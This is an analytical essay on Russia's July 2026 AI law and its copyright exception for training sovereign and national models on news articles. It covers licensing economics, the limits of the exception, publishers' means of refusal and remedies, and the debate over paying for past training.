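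A developer has good reasons to license articles from national newspapers rather than small local ones. One contract with a national newspaper brings in a large archive and removes an opponent who could afford to sue. A contract with a small-town weekly takes almost as much legal work and adds far fewer articles. The weekly's position is even weaker because copyright doesn't protect facts. Its most valuable material may be facts that no other newspaper has reported, such as a school closure or a council vote, and a developer can use those without licensing the article.

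Brookings finds that local newspapers, regional broadcasters and publishers in languages other than English are effectively absent from the licensing market. Being overlooked by English-speaking companies matters less in Russia, where developers need Russian text. But even there, a Moscow developer may want Kommersant's archive and see little point in approaching a district newspaper in Buryatia.

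A deal with a large AI company may bring in little money. Future, a British magazine publisher, described its payment from OpenAI as "not financially material". Future owns many titles and was negotiating with one of the richest buyers in the industry, so licences will probably not replace lost advertising for smaller Russian publishers.

Intermediaries have tried to bring smaller titles into the market by collecting rights from many publishers, selling access in one package and dividing the money. The US News/Media Alliance, for example, arranged for its members to join a licence with the AI company Bria. Digiday reports that publishers choose what to include and can still sell it elsewhere, and that Bria splits the revenue equally with them according to how much of their content it used. Digiday also reports on a marketplace run by Factiva, a news database owned by Dow Jones. About 5,000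 of the 30,000 publishers in Factiva's network have agreed to license their material for generative AI for royalties based on use.

These schemes make it cheaper to reach small publishers, but payment by use still favours publications whose articles appear in many answers. It would also miss much of the value of training, for the same reasons that usage is hard to count. The intermediary may also have its own interests. For example, Factiva's parent company owns The Wall Street Journal, which competes with some of the publishers Factiva represents.

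Danish publishers have gone further by negotiating together through DPCMO. It represents almost the whole Danish news industry, from private newspapers to the public broadcaster, so an AI company cannot easily sign with the largest publisher and ignore the rest. Yet most major generative AI companies have not signed with DPCMO, and no Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI. After OpenAI declined to join mediation, DPCMO announced a lawsuit against it in February 2026. Negotiating together can prevent large titles from taking all the money, but it may leave every publisher waiting for a deal if the law gives AI companies no strong reason to negotiate.

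Kommersant and the other large publishers would therefore have more to gain from a simple right to license than small newspapers would. This gives small newspapers a reason to want collective payment as well as individual contracts, with a formula that does not reward only the size of an archive. It is not a good argument for free training, under which they would receive nothing either. Small developers have a similar interest, since a standard licence at a published price would let them train on news even if they lack the money or legal staff to negotiate with every publisher.

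## The law signed in July 2026 and whom it lets train for free

When the government rewrote the March draft, it kept free training but reserved it for a small group of Russian models. According to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, the new text had 13 articles instead of 21 and a new title, "On Supporting the Development of AI Technologies". It applied only to large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build chatbots and other services.

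The new text also dropped the requirement that sovereign and national models be trained only on Russian data, which probably made Russian newspaper archives less valuable to developers seeking either status.

### A month from introduction to signature

A government commission approved the rewritten bill on 22 June, according to Vesti's *Правительство одобрило законопроект о поддержке ИИ в России* (2026). Three days later the government introduced it in the State Duma as Bill No. 1271570-8. Deputies passed it in all three readings within two days, according to CNews's *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026), and held the final vote on 8 July. The Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, approved it on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026).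 The president signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ.

Rights holders had little time to respond to the bill in parliament. Izvestia's *Запутались в нейросетях* (2026), an article about creators' demands for protection, came out on the day of the final vote. Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin said the government would set the specific rules in later regulations to avoid losing time, according to remarks that Linux.org.ru's *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации»* (2026) took from Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

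Accounts differ on how the June text handled copyright. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* reported that the government had left copyright and training on protected data to future regulations. But Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* reports that the bill introduced on 25 June contains a copyright exception for AI training.

The two accounts concern different stages of the bill, since www1.ru was describing the text before it reached the Duma. The exception was there by the first reading, when Izvestia reported that deputies had just approved a text allowing training on authors' works without payment. Together with Digital Policy Alert's description, this means the exception was in the bill from its introduction and deputies did not add it on the last day.

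Either the government restored the exception in the few days before 25 June, or www1.ru's summary was wrong. A mistake is the simpler explanation, because the government had removed other copyright provisions, including the rule on AI-generated works, and someone could easily have thought it had removed them all.

Deputies did change who counts as a developer. The government's version of the bill included individuals, but the final one mentions only companies and individual entrepreneurs, as Linux.org.ru's *Что изменит новый российский закон об ИИ для энтузиастов, обучающих ИИ на публичных данных* (2026) points out.

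### Which models are large enough

A large foundation model must have at least one billion parameters, be useful for many different tasks, and serve as a basis for other software. A program with three billion parameters that only sorts news stories by subject would therefore probably not count.

The threshold is low by current standards. Denuo notes that businesses generally use models with three billion parameters or more. Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a law firm's note for companies, gives examples of large foundation models: Sberbank's GigaChat, Yandex's YandexGPT, OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

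The law has no specific rule for counting the parameters of a model that a company has only adapted. Developers often leave a large model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, which may have far fewer than a billion parameters. Linux.org.ru expects regulators to assess the adapter together with the model it modifies.

A model below the threshold falls outside Law 243-FZ, so its developer cannot use the exception. The Civil Code's copyright rules still apply, and under them copying articles for training probably requires consent.

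### How a model becomes sovereign or national

To train for free, a developer must meet the size requirement, and its model must be sovereign or national. The two statuses differ mainly in how much of the model the developer must have built itself.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company under Russian control | The same |
| Control over the model | The developer determines its characteristics at every stage | The developer determines its essential characteristics, such as its structure, software and adjustable parameters |
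| Use of other models | Further training of a ready-made foreign model is not enough | The developer may build on a foreign model that has an open licence |
| Reproducibility | The developer must be able to repeat the whole development process, including training | No such requirement |
| Location | Data centres in Russia that belong to Russian companies | The same |
| State check | Compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |

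Control means more than half of the voting rights, which must belong to the Russian state, a region, a municipality, a Russian citizen who has no other citizenship, or entities that they control. A foreign partner could therefore own a large minority stake, and Denuo sees room for joint ventures. But a start-up would not qualify if a Russian founder with a second citizenship held 60% of the votes.

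The government still has to decide how developers will apply for either status and prove that their models respect traditional values. It will also draw up the exact list of essential characteristics for national models, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). Until it does, a company that has adapted a Chinese model cannot be sure that it has changed the model enough to qualify.

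Developers have reasons besides free training to seek a status. The law offers state support and access to some government data, and the government may reserve certain sectors for sovereign and national models.

An anonymous source in the IT market told the business outlet RBC that, under the June bill, Sberbank's model qualified as sovereign and Yandex's as national, according to Meduza. No state body had assessed either model by then. In April, business groups said that every Russian-developed model relied on foreign components and open datasets. Dropping the rule on Russian data removed part of that obstacle to qualifying.

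The rest depends on how strictly officials treat foreign components. Rossiyskaya Gazeta wrote that sovereign models may contain only domestic components. The law firms' summaries instead emphasise whether the developer controls the process and can repeat it. Sberbank would have to prove more under the newspaper's version.

The exception covers copying to train a sovereign or national model, but the state can hardly check a model's answers against traditional values until the developer has trained it. If a company trains a new model on newspaper articles and is then refused national status, a publisher could argue that the company never trained a national model and so infringed copyright from the start.

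The government could solve this by granting provisional status to models in development. Otherwise the exception will be safest for companies that obtain a status for an existing model and then train it further. These are likely to be large, established companies.

### What copying the exception permits

The exception is in paragraph 2 of Article 10, which Linux.org.ru quotes in full from the text the Duma adopted. It allows a developer to use a computer to extract, compare, classify and analyse the patterns in protected works. It also allows reproducing the works by "short-term recording" in computer memory, exclusively to train a sovereign or national model.

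The clause describes all this as accessing the information in a work to apply its contents in practice. This wording comes from Article 1270 of the Civil Code, under which applying a work's contents does not count as using the work, so someone who cooks from a recipe book does not need the author's permission. The drafters seem to have treated training as learning from an article rather than exploiting its text. Vorozhevich makes much the same argument for free training, although training requires copying the work and cooking from a recipe does not.

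The new clause closes two gaps in the March draft by expressly covering reproduction and related rights. It no longer mentions patents.

In another respect, the law gives developers less than the March draft did. The draft expressly allowed them to extract information to make a dataset, while the law permits only short-term recording and does not define "short-term".

Suppose a developer downloads a newspaper's open archive in April, removes the duplicates in May, trains a model from June to August and then keeps the files for the next version. The copies in working memory are clearly short-term, but by the end of August the archive has been on disk for five months, and the developer has no plan to delete it.

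The developer could reply that nobody can train a large model without first saving a dataset, so a court should not interpret the exception in a way that makes it useless. A publisher could point out that the drafters removed the reference to making datasets. The Civil Code also uses "short-term recording" in its rule on temporary copies, and a court might give the phrase the same meaning here.

Both arguments are reasonable. A court could accept a dataset that the developer deletes once training ends, but a permanent archive would be hard to describe as short-term. Two law firm summaries, Pepeliaev Group's and sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), do not mention the limit, which makes the exception look wider than it is.

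### A lawful copy or open access

The developer must also either have obtained its copy of the work lawfully or use a work that is both available to the public and open to analysis "without restriction by technical means". The Russian text joins these two conditions with *либо* ("or"), so meeting one is enough.

Denuo translates this second "and" as "and/or", which would let a developer rely on either part alone. The March draft worked roughly like that because it listed "available for analysis" as a separate condition, but the adopted wording requires both parts. A scraper that breaks through a paywall may be able to read an article, but the article is still not open to analysis without technical restriction.

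The law also requires the developer to have obtained the copy lawfully, a point the March draft left open. A company that downloads a pirated collection of magazines therefore does not meet this condition.

As in the March draft, piracy may still be a problem under open access. If somebody copies a subscriber-only investigation onto an open blog, a developer could collect it there and argue that it met both parts of the condition. The newspaper would answer that an unlawful post cannot make an article available under the exception. A court might well agree, but the drafters could have settled the matter by adding one word.

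Denuo interprets the law as prohibiting developers from getting around paywalls and subscriptions. But a developer that pays for an ordinary subscription is not getting around it, and can claim that the articles it downloads are lawful copies. Tanzilya Gurdina of Vedomosti complained that developers were already doing something close to this.

The newspaper's best reply relies on its subscription agreement. If the agreement allows only personal reading, the newspaper can argue that a company that subscribed to collect the archive did not obtain its copies lawfully. The developer would say that it obtained the copies lawfully and that any breach of contract came later, when it used them. The law does not resolve this, so subscriptions remain a risk for publishers.

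It is also unclear whether a simpler signal, such as a meta-tag marking a page as off limits to scrapers, counts as a technical restriction if it does not stop them.

The law does not mention payment. Denuo assumes that training under the exception will be free, which is almost certainly right. A developer needs no licence for an act that does not infringe copyright, and a rights holder can demand payment for it only if some other rule provides for that. The clause also does not require developers to notify publishers or name their sources.

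### One newspaper article, four developers

Suppose a newspaper publishes two articles about the central bank in April 2027, one that anyone can read on its site and one for subscribers only. Four developers want to train on them without a licence, and the law has not changed since it was signed in July 2026.

| Developer | Open article | Subscriber-only article |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian company with a sovereign model | Exempt | Arguably exempt with a paid subscription, but not if the company bypasses the paywall |
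| A Russian company with a national model built on a foreign open-source one | Exempt | The same |
| A Russian company with a model under one billion parameters | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| A foreign company | Not exempt | Not exempt |

The developers of the sovereign and national models have the same rights over both articles. The sovereign model's developer has met stricter requirements, but this does not let it copy more or keep its copies longer.

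For the national model, the exception covers only what the Russian company does itself, not the foreign company's training of the original model, perhaps on the same newspaper's older articles. The newspaper could in theory still sue the foreign company, but doing so abroad would be difficult, and the Russian company would meanwhile benefit from the original model.

The small model's developer is worst off. It would need a licence for the open article even if it were entirely Russian, stored all its data in Moscow and charged nothing. Linux.org.ru concludes that developers without a status can safely train only on openly licensed material such as Wikipedia, unless they sign contracts with rights holders or their representatives. The same applies to a company that has a much larger model but no status. One example is a bank that has further trained a Chinese model, which would have been covered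 under the March draft.

A foreign company gets no exemption, even if its model is very large and popular in Russia. A Russian subsidiary would not qualify either, because its foreign parent would control it.

This is an odd result, because developers had argued that licences would make Russian AI more expensive, yet the law spares the companies that can best afford to pay and leaves small developers to negotiate. Firm.One warns that developers of sovereign and national models may come to dominate the market, because entering it takes so much money, computing power and data, and because the state will support them. Free access to news would add to that advantage.

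The narrower exception lets publishers sell licences to every developer without a status, which they could hardly have done under the March draft. They will gain less if Sberbank and Yandex qualify, because the exception will then cover two of the most obvious Russian buyers and leave publishers mostly with smaller customers and foreign companies. Publishers could still sell the large developers permission to keep copies permanently.

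### What the exception leaves out

As under the March draft, the exception does not protect what a model produces. It also does not cover looking up articles to answer questions, and the law makes this clearer than the draft did by allowing copying "exclusively" for training. A newspaper can therefore demand payment when its articles are used in answers, even from the developer of a sovereign model.

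Companies that offer large foundation models must tell users who owns the rights to generated material and on what terms they can use it. The law does not decide who the owner is, so this duty does not solve the problem of works without a human author.

Publishers will also find it hard to find out whether a model was trained on their articles. Developers of sovereign and national models must keep technical documentation to show whether the model is safe to use, but it does not have to list the newspapers in the training data.

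The exception covers only copyright and related rights. News stories often also contain personal data, such as names, ages, addresses and details of people's health or criminal records. Denuo stresses that the law on personal data still applies in full, even to information on open websites. A developer could therefore be allowed to copy a court report under copyright law but still need a legal basis for processing the defendant's details.

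Linux.org.ru points out that existing copyright rules on the works in a dataset still apply to someone who trains a model at home and never shares it, even though that person has no users to inform.

### When free training begins

The training exception takes effect on 1 March 2027. RIA Novosti's *Путин подписал закон об обучении ИИ-моделей на объектах авторского права* (2026) and sl.legal both give this date for the clause itself. The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and some reports cause confusion by mentioning only that date, including *Владимир Путин подписал закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026) from the film industry news site ProfiCinema.

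A third date, 1 September 2032, concerns the use of AI models rather than copyright. If the government reserves a sector for sovereign and national models, organisations in that sector may keep using other models until then, provided that they were already using them on 1 March 2027 and the data stays in Russia.

The rules on sovereign and national status also start on 1 March 2027, so as of December 2026 no model has either status and no developer can use the exception. Even after that date, developers will not be able to train for free until the government has set up its procedure and approved the first model, unless it finds a way to cover models still awaiting a decision. The Codification Council's amendments to the Civil Code are also due to take effect on 1 March, so developers may never be able to use the exception as parliament passed it.

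## How a publisher can refuse under the new law

On 6 July 2026, the day before the Duma first voted on the AI bill, Kommersant reported that the Russian Book Union, the National Federation of the Music Industry, the Animated Film Association and some companies had asked the authorities to create conditions for licensing the works used in training. They complained that the new text reflected none of the comments they had sent in April. They addressed the appeal to Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin, the head of the presidential administration and the chair of the Duma's IT committee, according to SecurityLab's *Россия станет бесплатной площадкой для обучения нейросетей* (2026).

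The associations asked to help prepare amendments for the second reading and for legal terms on which developers would license works. Otherwise, they warned, authors would have less reason to create new work and Russia would become a free training ground for AI models. Vedomosti also reported a warning that free use would give technology giants a market advantage. The bill let rights holders forbid training, but according to Sostav's *Правообладатели требуют доработать законопроект об ИИ* (2026), their main complaint was that they would have to forbid it themselves and that the bill had no mechanism for licences.

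Five large publishers had pressed for licences in May, but SecurityLab and Sostav name no newspaper among the signatories. The unnamed companies may include one.

The music federation added that free training contradicted the Civil Code, and that models trained on songs, voices and performing styles could be used to imitate artists without payment. It is right about songs, because the law protects lyrics, melodies and recordings. But copyright does not cover a singing style, so a licensing rule would give a singer little protection against a model that sounds like her.

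The Duma took only two days to pass the bill, so the associations had almost no time to influence the text.

### The government's answer

Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko's office replied on 7 July. Rossiyskaya Gazeta quotes it as saying that, after discussions with business, the bill now let rights holders protect their content from training by "technical means", such as meta-tags on web pages. If a developer ignored the ban, the rights holder could make a claim. The office also promised to keep working on copyright with the industry, according to SecurityLab.

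The Big Data Association told Kommersant that rights holders kept control over what went into models. It saw nothing in the wording that would prevent a market in high-quality paid datasets. A publisher that can refuse does have something to sell, but a developer has little reason to pay for permission if a refusal is easy to ignore.

The adopted text supports only part of the government's answer. Under the text, one of the two ways to qualify for the exception is to use a public work that is open to analysis without restriction by "technical means". The reference to meta-tags comes from Grigorenko's office. The summaries by Denuo, Pepeliaev Group, sl.legal and Firm.One don't mention meta-tags or any new right to make a claim.

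The law firms' wording also suggests that "technical means" in the new law refers to real barriers. Denuo gives paywalls and subscriptions as examples, and sl.legal writes of restricted "access". A meta-tag does not restrict access. Article 1299 of the Civil Code already covers technical protection, meaning technology that controls access to a work or prevents or limits unauthorised acts. A developer could argue that "technical means" has a similar meaning and that a tag is only a request.

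A publisher could reply that the new clause concerns openness to *analysis*, which it can forbid with a tag while still letting people read the page. It could also cite the government's explanation from the week the Duma passed the law, which would help but would not bind a court.

The other way to qualify, lawfully obtaining a copy, causes a bigger problem because it does not require the work to be open to analysis. If downloading a page from an open site counts as lawfully obtaining a copy, the developer can ignore every tag on it. The publisher's best argument is that this reading would leave the condition about technical means with almost no effect. I expect that argument to be taken seriously, but the drafters could have avoided the problem by making the refusal apply to both ways of qualifying.

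The clause also reverses the usual default, set by Article 1229 of the Civil Code, that silence is not consent. If a newspaper leaves its open site unmarked, developers of sovereign and national models may now train on it. On 31 July, Vedomosti quoted the presidential adviser Elena Yampolskaya as saying that the new law does not cancel the Civil Code. The article's headline was that regulations in the autumn would address the creative industries' fears. Taken literally, her remark would mean that training still needs consent and the exception achieves nothing, so it is safer to treat it as a reassurance. Regulations could at least list the signals that developers must obey, which would help both sides.

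### What a crawler receives

A crawler is a scraper that follows links from page to page. Publishers can try to keep crawlers away from their articles in several ways, but some of these are only requests and do not block access.

The oldest method is robots.txt, a small text file at a fixed address on the site. It names crawlers and lists the parts of the site they should not visit. A newspaper can use it to exclude GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, while allowing the crawlers that put its articles into search results. RFC 9309 (2022), the technical standard for robots.txt, states that the file's rules are not a form of access authorisation, so the server still sends a forbidden page if a crawler requests it.

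A meta-tag is an instruction in the code of a single page, where readers do not see it. The crawler has to download the page to find the tag, so a developer that complies with the refusal then discards the downloaded copy.

| Method | What the crawler gets | Does it block access? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A list of pages to avoid | No |
| Meta-tag | The whole article, with an instruction attached | No |
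| Paywall that hides the text in the browser | Often the whole article | Only for ordinary readers |
| Login or paywall that keeps the text on the server | A headline or an opening paragraph | Yes, unless the crawler has an account |
| Blocking by the server | An error message | Yes, if the server recognises the crawler |

Publishers also lack an agreed tag for refusing AI training. The art site DeviantArt introduced one called "noai" in 2022, but developers have no general duty to recognise it. Microsoft announced in 2023 that it would treat an older tag, "noarchive", as a refusal of training. That tag asks search engines not to show stored copies of a page.

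Russian newspapers' pages show how confusing this could become. Kommersant's article about the July appeal carries the "noarchive" tag. Microsoft's policy would keep the article out of training, but a Russian developer could reasonably think the tag concerned only stored copies. The tags on Rossiyskaya Gazeta's article about the new right to refuse allow search engines to show excerpts of any length, but do not mention training. Vedomosti's tag concerns a web catalogue that Yandex closed. The newspapers may refuse training in robots.txt instead, but a developer that checked only these tags would find no clear refusal.

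A paywall is the safest choice legally, because it fits even the narrow reading of "technical means". But it is expensive for a newspaper that depends on advertising, because putting every article behind a login would drive away much of its audience.

### Where a refusal fails

A newspaper controls only its own site. If a news aggregator, a partner site or a reader's blog carries the same article without a tag, a crawler can collect it there. The law leaves open whether a refusal applies to the article itself or only to the page with the tag. In a dispute, the newspaper would argue that it had closed the work to analysis, even if the developer had found an open copy. A newspaper can require its partners by contract to repeat the tag, but those contracts do not bind a blogger.

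A tag also cannot remove copies that developers already hold. Suppose a developer collected a newspaper's archive in 2025, and the newspaper adds a tag in February 2027, just before the exception takes effect. The original copying probably needed consent. But if the developer trains a new model on the stored archive in April, the clause does not specify whether the articles must have been open at the time of collection or at the time of training. Adding the tag will not change a model already trained on the archive.

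A newspaper that blocks a company's crawler to refuse training may also lose readers who would have found its articles through search, because the company may use the same crawler to build its search index and gather training data. Google lets publishers refuse training for its Gemini models without leaving its search results, by blocking a separate name, Google-Extended, in robots.txt. Unless a Russian search company offers a similar choice, many newspapers will probably accept training to keep their traffic. This matters most with Yandex, which runs a major search engine and whose model may qualify for national status.

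Authors often have no say in the signal. A freelance columnist may keep the copyright in her articles, but the newspaper's web team sets the signal for crawlers. Novelists and musicians likewise depend on shops, libraries and streaming services. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Liu, Luo, Shan and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools such as robots.txt. Many artists did not know how the tools worked or could not set them on the sites that hosted their art. The November draft would also allow refusal by notice to a collective management organisation.

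### How often crawlers obey

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock, Luo and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt. They changed the file's rules on their institution's websites in a series of experiments and used 40 days of server logs to see how crawlers responded. The logs included 130 crawlers that identified themselves and many that did not. Crawlers were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

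TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, counts requests across its customers' sites. Its *State of the Bots* reports found that about 3% of AI crawlers' requests ignored robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024, and about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has an interest in the result because it sells a remedy. Part of the rise may come from publishers adding prohibitions to robots.txt, so that more requests count as violations.

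Even at 13%, crawlers would have respected the file in most cases. But a small share of violations can defeat a publisher's refusal, because a developer needs to copy an article only once. The true share may also be higher, since a crawler that pretends to be an ordinary browser is hard to count. Neither source covers how Russian developers gather training data, and the figures concern robots.txt, not the meta-tags that Grigorenko's office recommended.

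Liu and colleagues also found that blocking by intermediary services, which filter a site's traffic, gave stronger protection than robots.txt but had its own limits. A Russian newspaper that wants to refuse would therefore be better off using both a written signal, to make its wishes clear, and blocking, which is easier to defend in court as a technical restriction.

### Making a claim

Suppose a newspaper puts a no-training tag on its open articles in March 2027. In May it suspects that the developer of a national model has copied 1,000 of them. To win, it would need to prove several facts.

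A publisher must first show that it owns the exclusive right to each article. Employment contracts usually settle this for staff reporters' work, but not for freelance or agency material.

The publisher must then show that the developer copied its articles, which is much harder. Server logs record the name a crawler gave, its network address and the pages it requested. They are good evidence against a crawler that identifies itself, but no use if the developer hid the crawler's identity, hired a contractor or downloaded a ready-made dataset. The publisher can also prompt the model to reproduce its articles. A long, nearly exact passage would suggest that the model had trained on the text, though perhaps on a copy from another site. Failure to reproduce an article doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on it, because models do not memorise most of what they train on.

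The newspaper also needs proof that the tag was in place when the crawler visited. Russian litigants often ask a notary to record the contents of a web page. The newspaper could do this when it first adds the tag, then keep dated copies of its site's code.

Law 243-FZ does not require disclosure, which would make all this easier. A commercial court can order a company to hand over evidence, but the party asking must identify that evidence and explain what it would prove, so a newspaper cannot just demand to search the developer's servers. After finding its articles in the model's answers or a crawler in its own logs, it would do better to request specific records, such as the list of sites in a named dataset.

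Once the newspaper has proved copying, the developer should have to show that the exception applies, because the developer is relying on it. The outcome would then depend on whether the tag was a technical restriction and whether the developer had a lawful copy anyway. The newspaper would not need a tag against a developer whose model has neither status.

### What the publisher could win

Law 243-FZ sets no penalty for ignoring a refusal, and sl.legal notes that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties for breaches of the law in general. The newspaper would have to use the Civil Code.

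The "right to a claim" that the government offered adds little here. The Russian word for "claim", *pretenziya*, usually means a written demand sent before a lawsuit. Article 1252 of the Code already requires one company to send such a demand before suing another for damages or compensation over an exclusive right. The first company can sue if the other refuses or does not answer within 30 days.

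The newspaper could ask the court to order an end to the copying and award damages. To get damages, it would have to prove its loss, such as a licence it failed to sell. Article 1301 lets it choose compensation instead, without proving the size of the loss. The court can set compensation between 10,000 and 10 million roubles (about $130 to $130,000 at July's exchange rate). Legislators doubled the maximum from 5 million roubles in January 2026. Alternatively, the newspaper can claim twice the normal price of the right to use the work, but this is difficult without an established Russian price for training licences.

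If the court awarded the minimum for each of the 1,000 articles, the newspaper would receive 10 million roubles, which a large developer could easily afford. Courts can also reduce the total when one act infringes rights in many works. But a claim over an archive of 100,000 articles would start at a billion roubles, which might persuade a developer that a licence was cheaper.

The newspaper could also ask the court to order the destruction of infringing copies. Such an order would clearly cover a dataset stored on the developer's disks, but it would cover the model only if the court decided that the weights contained copies of the articles, as the Munich court did with song lyrics. Otherwise the developer could delete the dataset, pay the compensation and keep selling access to a model trained on the newspaper's work.

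## The proposal to pay for past training and why it was dropped

A newspaper that wants money for training done before 2027 has to sue under the Civil Code and prove that the developer copied its articles. In August 2026, a group of officials and lawyers proposed that developers make a one-off payment for past training, which would have been easier for rights holders. By mid-November, the Codification Council had dropped the idea.

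### Why the question reopened

The council discussed the AI law on 16 July, the day before the Federation Council approved it. Krasheninnikov announced that the council would draft amendments by the autumn to regulate dealings between developers and rights holders, according to people who described the meeting to Vedomosti.

Its deputy chair, Lidia Mikheeva, pointed to two conflicts with the Civil Code. The law limited exclusive rights, which Article 1229 allows only the Code itself to do. It also assumed that a person who helps generate content with AI may own rights in it, without defining how much that person has to contribute. The Code protects a work only if its author made a creative contribution.

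Parliament could have resolved both conflicts without requiring anyone to pay for training, by moving the free exception into the Code. But the amendments gave rights holders a second chance to argue for payment.

They also appeared to have the president's support. Unnamed people familiar with the process told Vedomosti that at the end of July, Vladimir Putin instructed the government and relevant organisations to work on amendments protecting rights holders. He had signed the law only days earlier. Krasheninnikov confirmed that the council had set up a working group to resolve the conflicts.

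Besides Krasheninnikov and Mikheeva, the group included:

- Elena Pavlova, who heads the intellectual property section of a state private law research centre
- Zhanna Alekseeva, a deputy culture minister
- Ivan Lebedev, a deputy minister of digital development
- Igor Drozdov, deputy chairman of the state development corporation VEB.RF

Vedomosti's list, which is incomplete, includes nobody from a newspaper, an authors' society or an AI company. Krasheninnikov said the members held different positions and were still looking for common ground. He hoped to have proposals ready by the end of September.

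Two members had already suggested ways to pay rights holders. Pavlova described Chinese "rights exchanges", where rights holders voluntarily upload their content and are paid each time someone uses it to generate something with AI. Drozdov had raised collective management in June, at the same St Petersburg legal forum where Vedomosti's head of legal affairs demanded contracts. One version he mentioned would copy Russia's levy on blank media.

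Under that levy, manufacturers and importers pay 1% of the value of equipment that can copy music and video, including smartphones, computers and blank discs. The Russian Union of Right Holders collects the money and distributes it to composers, filmmakers and other rights holders, without anyone checking which songs the owner of a particular phone has copied.

An exchange can pay only for works that someone has uploaded to it, so it would do little for a newspaper whose archive a developer copied in 2024. A levy could cover past training because it does not depend on a record of each use.

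### The payment proposed in August

On 17 August, Vedomosti reported that large technology companies might have to pay for training they had already carried out. The amendments would have changed Law 243-FZ and Part Four of the Civil Code. They would have treated training as a use of works protected by copyright and related rights, and let rights holders publicly forbid it, according to the advertising trade publication Sostav.

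Kommersant later reported that the proposal would also have required developers to make a one-time payment for training done before the amendments took effect. The government would have set the payment procedure, BFM.ru reported on 18 August.

The proposal went further than the publishers' request in May for licences. A licence agreed in 2027 covers future copying, but a model trained on a newspaper's archive in 2024 may keep earning money for years. The one-off payment would have given the newspaper something for that model too.

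The size of the payments would have depended almost entirely on the government. A flat fee per company would have been hard on small developers. A fee based on the number of works would have required lists of them, and a fee based on revenue would have required someone to decide how much of a bank's or search engine's income came from AI. The procedure would also have had to specify whether newspapers shared the money with novelists, photographers and musicians, and by what formula.

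The most important question was whether a developer that paid could still be sued over the same training. If the payment had settled all claims, developers might have welcomed it as a cheap way to end their legal risk, while a large publisher with good evidence could have lost the chance to bring a valuable case. Otherwise, developers would have paid and still had to defend themselves in court. The August reports describe the payment only as remuneration, which does not show whether it would have settled claims.

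### Who drafted it

Reports differ on where the proposal came from. BFM.ru wrote on 28 August that it came from the Duma. Sostav credited the working group under Krasheninnikov the same day, as did Kommersant in November.

The confusion probably arises because Krasheninnikov chairs both the Codification Council and the Duma committee on state-building and legislation. A journalist could easily describe a draft from his working group as a proposal from the Duma.

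The proposal more likely came from the working group. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the council's press service said the group had prepared the amendments that the council considered in November. After that meeting, Kommersant reported that the draft still had to go to the Duma. The one-off payment was therefore a proposal within an advisory body in August, and the council could remove it without a parliamentary vote.

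### The developers' counter-proposal

The Alliance in the Field of Artificial Intelligence, an industry group, answered in a letter to Krasheninnikov dated 27 August. Its members include Sber, Yandex, the social media company VK, the mobile operators MTS and Beeline, T-Bank and the oil company Gazprom Neft, according to the business news agency Prime. Sber and Yandex make two of the models most likely to qualify for free training under Law 243-FZ, so they had a lot to lose from the amendments.

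The alliance asked for a rule in the Civil Code similar to the exception in Article 10 of the AI law. Under this rule, developers could train on "lawfully obtained or publicly available works" unless the rights holder had set technical restrictions. This would have addressed Mikheeva's complaint about Article 1229 without requiring payment.

The alliance's wording may have protected newspapers with AI companies among their subscribers better than Law 243-FZ does. Under the law, a developer that has lawfully obtained a copy can argue that technical restrictions do not matter, but in Prime's summary of the letter, the restriction seems to apply to lawfully obtained works as well. But the wording may have been worse for newspapers in another way, since neither Prime nor Sostav mentions sovereign or national status, and without that limit every developer could have trained for free.

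The alliance argued that new restrictions and financial obligations would make Russian AI services less competitive. It also said that paying for every text, picture and piece of music was practically impossible, because developers often cannot identify the owner or tell what a particular work contributed to the model. The Big Data Association also opposed the one-off payment, according to Kommersant. Both organisations said developers could not reconstruct their old datasets.

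The competitiveness argument applies differently to a payment for past training. Unlike a fee for future training, a single payment would not have raised the cost of each new model, but it would still have taken money that companies could have spent on chips and staff. Like licence fees, it would have fallen mainly on Russian companies, though any that entered the market later would have paid nothing. Whether it would have done serious damage depends on the amount, which the government had not yet set when the alliance objected.

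According to Sostav's summary, music industry representatives told Vedomosti that posting a work openly online does not mean agreeing to its commercial use. They complained that the alliance's model would leave authors to protect their own works. Experts suggested compromises, including a single register of permissions and refusals, machine-readable marks and a central compensation system.

The register and the marks would have helped only with future training. Central compensation was the only proposal that could have covered past training, and the alliance's letter ruled it out.

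### From the forum to the warning about a levy

A few days later, the technology companies gave a "yes and no" answer on paying for training during a discussion of relations between media companies and AI developers at the Eastern Economic Forum in Vladivostok, Vedomosti reported on 2 September.

That answer can be consistent, because a company may buy a clean archive from a newspaper by contract and still oppose a law that makes it pay for everything it has ever collected. But voluntary deals would let each developer decide whom to pay, and the media side wanted more than occasional purchases. In August, media companies and the music industry had called for clear licensing rules and fair payment whenever developers trained commercial models on protected content, according to Sostav.

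On 18 September, the IT industry association APKIT warned that compulsory payments for training on publicly available content could become a charge on AI itself, according to Vedomosti. A payment does look more like a tax the less it depends on what a developer used. A company that trained only on its own documents and licensed material could pay as much as one that copied every newspaper in the country.

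Together, though, the industry's objections ruled out almost every kind of compulsory payment. The industry argued that developers could not pay for particular works because they could not identify them, and should not pay a general charge because it was not tied to particular works. Russia already accepts that weakness in its levy on blank media, through which a person who buys a laptop for accounting indirectly pays for music copying.

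### Would the payment have been retroactive?

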